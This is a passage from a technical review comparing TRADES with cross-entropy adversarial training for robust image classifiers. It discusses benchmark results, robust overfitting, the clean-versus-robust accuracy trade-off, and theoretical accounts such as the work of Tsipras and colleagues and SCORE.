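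Their remedy gives the attacker a different objective from the defender. The attacker maximises the largest gap between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. This takes one search per wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the point found, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error and so is suitable to minimise. When used as an attack for evaluation, the method matched AutoAttack on strong CIFAR-10 networks.

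The KL attack in TRADES has the same gap. If the clean prediction is 0.95 for the true class and 0.05 for the second class, the divergence is 2.02 at point A and 0.51 at point B, so the attack also ends at A, where the predicted class hasn't changed.

For KL the problem remains even with two classes. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the attacker can reach either (0.49, 0.51), which flips the answer, or (0.9999, 0.0001), which increases confidence in the original answer. The divergences are 0.38 and 0.60, so an attacker maximising KL chooses the second point. The expression in Theorem 3.1 avoids this problem because it grows only as the perturbed score moves towards the opposite sign. With two classes, an exact search would therefore find a flip whenever one exists.

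## Which loss gives the more robust classifier?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that their TRADES network classified 84.92% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 56.61% after a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues' cross-entropy method scored 87.30% and 47.04%. TRADES therefore gained nearly ten points of robust accuracy and lost about two points of clean accuracy. It also formed the basis of the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions.

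On CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy between TRADES and cross-entropy adversarial training is now about one point when both use the same network and are trained equally carefully. On some other datasets it disappears or reverses. Most of the original ten-point gap came from a weak baseline.

### What was wrong with the 2019 comparison

Under AutoAttack, the TRADES network scores 53.08%, according to the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain, and Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%. Each score is three points or slightly more below its result under the 20-step attack, but the gap is still nine points, so the choice of the 20-step attack doesn't explain it.

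The weakness of the original cross-entropy baseline is a better explanation. Later in 2019, Mądry's own lab released a ResNet-50, trained with the same loss, that scores 49.25% under AutoAttack. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% with the same loss on a WRN-28-10, almost seven points above the original baseline. In the same setup, TRADES reached 51.91%, a little less than Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES model, which used a slightly deeper network.

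Rice, Wong and Kolter proposed the main reason in 2020. Ordinary image classifiers usually tolerate long training. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images tends to peak soon after a cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and then fall, while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting, because the network is fitting the particular perturbed images it trains on in ways that no longer help on new ones.

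The remedy is early stopping. During training, the researcher regularly attacks a set of held-out images, records the robust accuracy, and at the end keeps the weights that scored best instead of the last ones. In Gowal and colleagues' basic setup, robust accuracy peaked about 75 minutes into a 90-minute run, or roughly epoch 167 of 200, not long after the second learning-rate cut at epoch 150. The published TRADES script in effect stopped early, because it cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and finished at epoch 76. The 2019 comparison therefore compared TRADES, stopped near its peak, with a method that probably trained past its own peak.

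Rice and colleagues argued that plain adversarial training with early stopping "can actually achieve the same robust performance" as newer methods. Their network has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack, against 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. But their network is a WRN-34-20, while the TRADES network is a WRN-34-10, which is half as wide and has roughly a quarter of the parameters. When Gowal and colleagues moved plain adversarial training from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-34-20, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.91%, so some of Rice and colleagues' score probably comes from network size. Early stopping closed most of the 2019 gap, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it closed all of it.

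### The 2020 comparison on equal terms

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to test which design choices matter. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 trained for 200 epochs on batches of 128 images, with random crops and flips. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters. They trained two networks for each setting and applied early stopping to both, using a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images. They then ran a much stronger test on the network with the better validation score, using all 10,000 test images.

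That test runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and on the difference of logits ratio, with five restarts each. It then runs MultiTargeted, an attack that tries to push each image towards each wrong class in turn. The results agree closely with AutoAttack's. For Rice and colleagues' network, the two tests give 53.38% and 53.42%.

They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures. Carmon and colleagues had selected these images in 2019 for their resemblance to CIFAR-10. The images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so a separate classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images labeled them. Half of every training batch came from the extra set.

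| Method | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy adversarial training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

TRADES leads by 1.11 points without the extra images and by 1.04 with them. MART ties with TRADES in one setting and trails plain adversarial training in the other, and weak attacks make it look more robust than it is.

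The one-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in training. Over ten repeats of the baseline, robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points, or ±0.25 with the extra images, and the lead is more than four times that spread. The TRADES figure could be slightly inflated because it is the better of two runs. If those runs vary as much as the baseline's did, choosing the better one adds about 0.13 points on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because that estimate assumes the validation score picks the better network, and 1,024 images are too few to do that reliably.

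The loss of clean accuracy is less certain. Without extra images, the baseline's clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.20 points across runs, and the difference is 2.11 points, less than twice that. With extra images, the standard deviation is 0.25 points and the difference is 2.57 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Is it the attack or the update?

TRADES changes both the attack and the weight update, so either change could explain its lead. To separate their effects, Gowal and colleagues paired each update with three attack losses: cross-entropy, KL, and the margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. The "weak test" below is a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss, and the "strong test" is the full set of attacks.

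| Update | Attack raises | Clean | Weak test | Strong test | Strong test, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Cross-entropy | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| Cross-entropy | margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
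| TRADES | margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

Robustness depends more on the loss used to update the model than on the loss used to generate the attack. Whichever attack loss is used, the TRADES update scores higher than the cross-entropy update on the strong test, by 2.0 to 3.4 points without extra images and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with them.

The KL attack helps much less. With the cross-entropy update, it lowers robust accuracy by 2.27 points and raises clean accuracy by more than three, as one would expect if ignoring the label weakens the training attack. With the TRADES update, it lowers robust accuracy by 0.85 points without extra images and raises it by 0.47 with them. On CIFAR-10 alone, the best combination in the table is the TRADES update with the ordinary cross-entropy attack, whereas the method Zhang and colleagues published uses the KL attack.

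The weak test understates the advantage of TRADES. Standard TRADES and standard adversarial training are nearly tied on it, at 53.85% and 53.87%, and with extra images standard adversarial training is slightly ahead, at 61.46% against 61.11%. Under the stronger attacks, accuracy falls by 3.07 points for the cross-entropy network and by only 1.94 for TRADES. In other cases, weak attacks have made a new defence look better than it was. When the cross-entropy network was trained on the margin attack, it lost about six points between the two tests, a sign of gradient masking.

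### Closing the gap without changing the loss

TRADES gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. Another way to make that trade is to train against a stronger attacker than the one used in testing. Gowal and colleagues raised the training radius from 8/255 to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255.

| Method | Training radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
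|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| Cross-entropy | 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| Cross-entropy | 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

At a radius of 9.6/255, plain adversarial training is 0.10 points behind TRADES in robust accuracy and 0.86 points ahead in clean accuracy. With extra images, the larger radius closes only about a third of the gap. Without extra images, clean accuracy falls and then rises as the radius grows, probably because of the 1.20-point noise rather than a real trend.

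Gowal and colleagues also tried larger radii with TRADES but found no gain similar to the one with cross-entropy, perhaps because the weight β already controls the same trade-off. The crossed design also provides a tuned TRADES to compare with the tuned cross-entropy baseline. On CIFAR-10 alone, the TRADES update with the cross-entropy attack reached 52.76%, which is 0.95 points above the best cross-entropy network in the radius test. So the TRADES update seems to keep a small advantage when both methods are tuned, at least in this setup.

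Several other changes affect robust accuracy about as much as the choice of loss. The next table lists the gain from making each change alone to the same baseline, a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training that reaches 50.80% robust accuracy.

| Change | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Smooth activation function (Swish) instead of ReLU | 0.8 |
| Training radius of 9.6/255 | 1.01 |
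| TRADES | 1.11 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 |
| TRADES update with cross-entropy attack | 1.96 |
| Larger network (WRN-34-20) | 2.11 |
| 500,000 extra images | 7.61 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average for prediction. It adds almost no computation, and it holds robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

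The gains from TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and the larger network are roughly additive. Their sum would bring the baseline to 56.2%, and Gowal and colleagues measured 56.82% when they combined them. By this estimate, the TRADES loss accounts for about a fifth of the improvement.

The choice of extra training images can matter nearly as much as the loss. Selecting a new set of 500,000 images by the same procedure as Carmon and colleagues, but with a different classifier, raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points over their set. Doubling the number to a million lowered it by 0.23 points, probably because the added images looked less like CIFAR-10.

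### Newer networks and other data

Most of this evidence comes from one family of convolutional networks on one dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 benchmark, is much broader. It fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks, transformers (which use attention instead of convolution) and hybrids. Each network is trained with both losses on six small datasets, including photographs of aircraft, flowers and cars, with settings tuned separately for each combination. Training uses the same attack for both losses, ten steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy at ε = 4/255. Its "TRADES" is therefore the TRADES update with a cross-entropy attack, the pairing that did best on CIFAR-10 alone in the crossed design.

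TRADES gave the more robust classifiers overall. The benchmark ranks small, medium and large networks separately, and TRADES took eight of the nine top-three places. Its lead grew with network size. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained most from TRADES, while the two losses did about equally well on attention-based networks.

Only one network, a small EdgeNeXt, appears in those top places with both losses, which allows a direct comparison. Its accuracy, averaged over all the tests, is 48.9% with TRADES and 42.9% with cross-entropy. This six-point difference is far larger than the one on CIFAR-10, but the average covers clean images and common corruptions such as blur and noise, as well as attacks in three norms. TRADES may help with some of these for reasons largely unrelated to the attack used in training.

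The benchmark's case for switching losses between pretraining and fine-tuning is weaker. Its robust pretraining always used adversarial cross-entropy, so switching means fine-tuning with TRADES. Switching did best on five of six datasets, which the benchmark reports as significant (p = 0.041). But if each loss were equally likely to win on each dataset, switching would win on five or more of the six about 11% of the time. The average scores with and without a switch didn't differ significantly.

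Teymourian and colleagues (2026) ran the two methods on four datasets as baselines for faster training methods. They used β = 6 throughout and measured robustness with AutoAttack. The datasets included PathMNIST, which has small images of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST, which has images of kidney cells.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
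|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 79.37 | 46.15 | 78.45 | 46.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 83.34 | 47.17 | 80.43 | 47.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 53.57 | 22.88 | 55.42 | 22.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 57.97 | 25.20 | 57.76 | 24.85 |
| PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 77.62 | 50.70 | 75.25 | 48.28 |
| PathMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 79.16 | 49.47 | 56.96 | 38.00 |
| TissueMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 57.75 | 48.56 | 53.43 | 42.71 |

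Across the four networks tested on each CIFAR dataset, TRADES leads by an average of 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 and trails by 0.14 on CIFAR-100. Both differences are within the usual variation between runs. All the WRN-28-10 scores are lower than Gowal and colleagues', probably because training lasted about 30 epochs instead of 200. Shorter training also leaves less time for robust overfitting, so neither method has much to gain from early stopping.

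On the medical images TRADES does worse, and sometimes fails outright. With a ResNet-18 or a SENet-18 on PathMNIST, its accuracy is 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, in every run. A network that gives the same answer for every image would produce this result, and Teymourian and colleagues describe that behaviour for another method with the same accuracy. The divergence term is zero in this state, so it does not help the network recover.

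On PathMNIST, WRN-28-10 has a robust accuracy of 38.00% with a spread of 13.76 points over three runs. This looks like a mixture of two ordinary runs and one collapsed run, since two runs near 48% and one at 18.64% would give almost exactly those numbers. Even the ordinary runs would then be slightly behind cross-entropy.

A smaller β or a more gradual start to training might have prevented the collapses, and β = 6 suited CIFAR-10. The medical results are fair evidence that TRADES needs retuning on new data, but not that it would do worse than cross-entropy adversarial training after retuning. The cross-entropy method has no β to tune.

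Teymourian and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks at budgets other than the 8/255 used in training, and the results complicate the question of which loss is more robust. The figures are accuracies of a PreActResNet-18 under PGD.

| Attack budget | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |
| TRADES | 69.05 | 61.16 | 45.87 | 32.59 | 20.05 |

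Cross-entropy gives one to two points higher accuracy against weaker attackers, the two losses tie near the training budget, and TRADES is three points higher at 17/255. These accuracies were measured with PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the crossing point may be elsewhere. Even so, nearly all published tables compare the losses at a single budget, which can hide a real difference in how quickly accuracy falls as the attacker gets stronger.

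Neither study compares the losses on the full ImageNet dataset, where cross-entropy has mostly become the default. All five robustly pretrained networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* were trained on ImageNet with adversarial cross-entropy, and the benchmark describes it as the preferred method for large systems. Memory is one likely reason. Teymourian and colleagues estimate that TRADES needs about three times as much memory per batch as cross-entropy training, because its update handles the clean and perturbed images together. If the benchmark is right that the benefit of TRADES grows with network size, the networks that would gain most from it are also those for which the extra memory is hardest to provide.

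### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks more than 120 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and TRADES is common near the top. This is weak evidence for the loss, because the leading entries also use very large networks and extra images, and they are rarely compared with the same setup trained on cross-entropy.

Croce and colleagues' list shows roughly where progress came from, because some teams submitted several networks that differ mainly in size or training data. These figures are from the early 2022 version.

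| Entry | Extra images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 real | WRN-28-10 | 62.76 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 real | WRN-70-16 | 65.87 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | PreActResNet-18 | 58.50 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-28-10 | 63.38 |
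| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 66.10 |

Extra images, real or generated, add about nine points for the WRN-70-16. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters, adds about three. A much smaller PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images beats a WRN-70-16 trained without any.

Better training methods have also helped, though by less. Without extra images, the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES scores 53.08%. Another WRN-34-10 on the list reaches 56.17% with adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that trains against the worst small change to the weights as well as to the image.

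Scores have continued to rise since then. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page, which collects benchmark results, lists a 2023 entry by Peng and colleagues at 71.1% and one by Zekai Wang and colleagues at 70.7%, both with a WRN-70-16. The page has only three entries and doesn't show the current best. Bartoldson and colleagues had already reported 73.7% in 2024. Wang and colleagues' gain came mainly from better generated images. With the same WRN-70-16 design, robust accuracy has gone from 57.1% with no extra images to 66.1% with 100 million generated ones and 70.7% with better ones. This total rise is more than ten times the one-point difference between the two losses.

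## How much clean accuracy does each loss cost, and why?

A network with ordinary training classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training with cross-entropy or TRADES usually lowers that by eight points or more. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* lists 95.2% for ordinary training, 87.3% for cross-entropy adversarial training and 84.0% for TRADES, which are drops of 7.9 and 11.2 points. However, the cross-entropy scores match those of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which was a weak baseline for robustness. Gowal and colleagues compared the two losses on equal terms and found clean accuracy about two points lower with TRADES.

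### The price of a larger β

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST, each with ten values of β. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, using 20 steps at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. The table gives results for seven of the ten values.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
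| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 99.16 | 95.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy worsens as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy. Going from 1 to 3 adds 5.0 and loses 3.2, and going from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 and loses 2.1. On MNIST, the whole sweep lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

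The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends on network size. The larger WRN-34-10 goes from 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1 to 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6, gaining about two robust points for each clean point lost. The ResNet-18 gains only slightly more than one robust point per clean point lost between β = 1 and β = 5.

### What plays the part of β in cross-entropy training?

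The plain min-max loss has a single term, so it has no weight to adjust. One can instead change the training radius, as Gowal and colleagues did to close most of the gap to TRADES, or mix clean images into each batch. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tried both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. Each row below shows robust accuracy against an attacker with that row's radius, so robust accuracies can be compared within a row but not between rows.

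| Radius | Clean, all perturbed | Clean, half and half | Robust, all perturbed | Robust, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20 | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 90.13 | 69.92 | 69.10 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 88.27 | 57.79 | 55.60 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 41.93 | 37.56 |

At 8/255, making half of each batch clean recovers 5.2 points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Lowering β from 5 to 1 in TRADES gives a similar ratio of clean accuracy gained to robust accuracy lost.

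Half and half is one setting of a more general loss, in which a weight w between 0 and 1 divides the training between clean and perturbed images:

$$(1-w)\,H\big(y,p(x)\big) + w\,H\big(y,p(x')\big)$$

Setting w = 0 gives ordinary training, as does setting β = 0 in TRADES. Setting w = 1 gives plain adversarial training, which still produces a useful classifier, whereas a very large β in TRADES produces a network that gives every image the same output. A bad choice of w is therefore less harmful than a bad choice of β.

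The two terms can also work against each other. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) compares the parameter updates from the clean loss and the adversarial loss, and finds that they conflict more as the attack budget grows. *ExGrad* (2026) drops the fixed weight between the terms. At each step it computes three candidate gradients at the same model parameters, checks how each would change the margin on the current adversarial examples, and combines them into one update. This update can subtract the clean gradient, not just reduce its weight.

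### A conflict in the data

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some drop in clean accuracy may be unavoidable whichever loss is used. They construct a two-class problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

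With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has mean 0.04·y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.997% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 against the label moves the average to −0.04·y, and accuracy falls to 0.003%. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but this attack can't change its sign, because that takes a shift of more than 1.

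Their Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, not just these two. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then the robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%.

The proof uses an attack that makes the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. On clean data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of examples with that label. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is the case for 95% of examples with that label. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so it can't be right in both. Answering −1 gains a little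 clean accuracy and loses nineteen times as much robust accuracy.

More data doesn't help, since the theorem concerns the distribution itself. Changing the loss only picks a different point on the same curve. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained on the ordinary hinge loss has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while training on the adversarial version of that loss gives the weak features no weight and makes both accuracies equal to p.

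"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" tests the mechanism on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. The adversarially trained version ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the attacker's strength. Ordinary classifiers trained on only the most strongly correlated pixels gained clean accuracy and lost robustness as weaker pixels were added. This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists in real images, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from it.

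### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, think the mechanism is mostly irrelevant to standard image datasets. For each dataset, they found the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

| Dataset | Closest pair, test to training | Closest pair, training images | Usual ε |
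|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 out of 255 in at least one pixel value, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

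If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other class, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to radius r. The proof constructs one that measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An unmodified frog image is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 2r from every other class. An attack of size r can raise the first distance to at most r and lower the others to no less than r, so the frog class is still the closest or, at worst, tied.

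The theorem requires separation across all possible images, but the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that extending their conclusion to the whole distribution requires assuming that the data are representative. A sample can be well separated even when accuracy and robustness conflict. If we draw 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' problem with the numbers above, any two with different labels will differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attack can change each feature by only 0.08. Yet no classifier for that problem can be both accurate and robust. The measured distances are therefore compatible with there being no conflict between accuracy and robustness in CIFAR-10, but they can't establish it.

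Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of problems in which the sign of one feature always gives the label. A linear classifier learns that rule from a sample and scores 100% on clean test data. Every problem in the family also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but that classifier depends on a yes-or-no function of the other features, and the family allows any such function. With 50 of these features there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a sample shows the function's value only for the combinations it contains.

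Yang and colleagues offer evidence about why clean accuracy falls. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and compared accuracy on training and test images. The last column gives their estimate of how steeply the output changes within the perturbation set, averaged over test images.

| Method | Clean, training | Clean, test | Robust, test (10-step PGD) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
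| Ordinary | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.7 |
| Cross-entropy adversarial | 99.84 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 99.76 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 99.78 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.4 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.1 |

The robust networks fit the clean training images almost perfectly but lose 14 to 16 points on new ones, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. Their clean accuracy therefore falls because they generalise less well, not because they are too small to fit both clean and adversarial images. TRADES also has the higher clean accuracy here at every β, the reverse of Gowal and colleagues' result, which suggests that the two-point difference between the losses depends on how long and how carefully one trains.

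Network capacity can still affect clean accuracy. On MNIST with the smaller of two networks, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 98.96% to 97.54% and robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%. Training accuracy also fell, to 97.50%, so this network was too constrained to fit the data.

If poor generalisation causes the drop in clean accuracy, standard remedies should help. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, this raised TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% clean and 54.37% robust accuracy to 94.10% and 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 1.7 points for cross-entropy adversarial training and 0.2 points for TRADES with β = 6, so most of the drop remained.

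### Too few examples

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a mechanism for the generalisation account by showing that correct extra data can make a model worse. Its example is a noiseless linear regression with three weights and one training point, (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit that point, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm, which sets the first two weights to zero.

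Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 1) and the fitted weights are (0, 0, 1), so only the first weight is off, by 2. After adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 2, the shortest weights that fit both points are (1, 1, 1). The first weight's error falls from 2 to 1, but the second weight, which was exact, is now off by 1.

Whether the fit has improved depends on how much each input varies in the population. If the first two inputs have variance 1, the average squared error falls from 4 to 2. If the second instead has variance 10, the error rises from 4 to 11. Adversarial training similarly adds correctly labelled points near the training images. Fitting them changes the network's predictions between the training points, and those changes can add more error than they remove. With enough data, they no longer introduce errors.

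The paper tests the prediction on CIFAR-10 and finds that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues had seen an apparently opposite pattern, in which adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, particularly on MNIST, and hurt it when there were more. Both findings may be parts of one curve. Min and colleagues proved in 2020, for a simpler model and a weak attacker, that the gap first grows with the amount of data and then closes. The gap never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

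Robust self-training adds unlabelled images, which are easy to collect, to adversarial training. The paper proves that for noise-free linear regression, this never raises clean error above that of the ordinary fit. The table compares a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without the 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues selected. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step attack.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
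|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images also raise the ordinary classifier's accuracy, to 96.4%, so the drop in clean accuracy should be measured from there. Cross-entropy adversarial training now lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9, and TRADES by 6.7 instead of 11.2. Half a million imperfectly labelled images therefore remove about two fifths of the drop, which is hard to explain if the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies entirely in the data. The remaining drop could be unavoidable, or it could disappear with more images.

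### Does the loss ask for too much?

A different explanation puts the fault in the definition of robustness. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the fact that an image's true label can be a distribution. A blurry animal might be a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. Write p_d(x) for that true distribution and p(x) for the network's prediction. The usual robust error, in its KL form, is

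$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The target at the perturbed image x′ is the label distribution of the clean image x. Most people in the field accept that small perturbations shouldn't change the top label, but this loss also requires every probability to stay the same. If blurring the animal a little more makes the probability that it is a cat 0.7, the loss penalises a network that correctly outputs 0.7. TRADES imposes the same requirement, because it penalises any difference between p(x) and p(x′).

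Pang and colleagues replace the target with the true distribution at the perturbed image. They call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and an adversary can perturb either into the other. Their true label distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). One model predicts these distributions exactly, and a constant model predicts (0.8, 0.2) for both inputs.

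| Model | Usual robust error | SCORE | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.135 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Flat | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

The flat model scores better than the true distribution under the usual error and TRADES, and only SCORE ranks them correctly. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true distribution isn't an optimally robust model of itself, and suggest that this mismatch is one of the essential reasons for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

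It is less certain that distorted probabilities reduce accuracy. Both models in the table choose the first class for both inputs, so the flat one makes no extra errors. Flattening reduces accuracy only if it changes the top class, which it need not do when the true top label is constant within every perturbation set. In practice, a network that the loss pushes towards flatness may well misclassify more images, but this has to be tested by experiment.

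### Bounds for a true distance

SCORE can't be minimised directly because doing so requires the gradient of the true label distribution with respect to the image. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate these gradients but found the estimates too noisy. They instead replace KL with a distance metric D, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to B is never longer than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. KL is not a metric, and it violates the triangle inequality in the worked image used earlier, where the direct divergence from label to perturbed prediction is 0.916 but the divergences through the clean prediction sum to only 0.357 + 0.208 = 0.565.

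With a true metric, two uses of the triangle inequality give

$$\big|R^{D}_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average of the largest distance between p_d(x) and p_d(x′) over the perturbation set. It measures how much the true label distribution changes nearby and doesn't depend on the network.

The upper bound means that training on the usual error also pushes down SCORE, up to a constant. The lower bound means that this stops working once the usual error falls below C, when a lower training loss means a model that is too smooth. In the two-input world, measured by the sum of absolute differences, C is 0.4. The true model has a usual error of 0.4 and a SCORE of 0. The flat model has a usual error of 0.2, so its SCORE must be at least 0.2, and it is exactly 0.2. In a one-dimensional demonstration where Pang and colleagues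 knew the true distribution, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise at roughly the step where the usual error reached that value.

A metric also ties the two adversarial losses together. For any β of at least 1,

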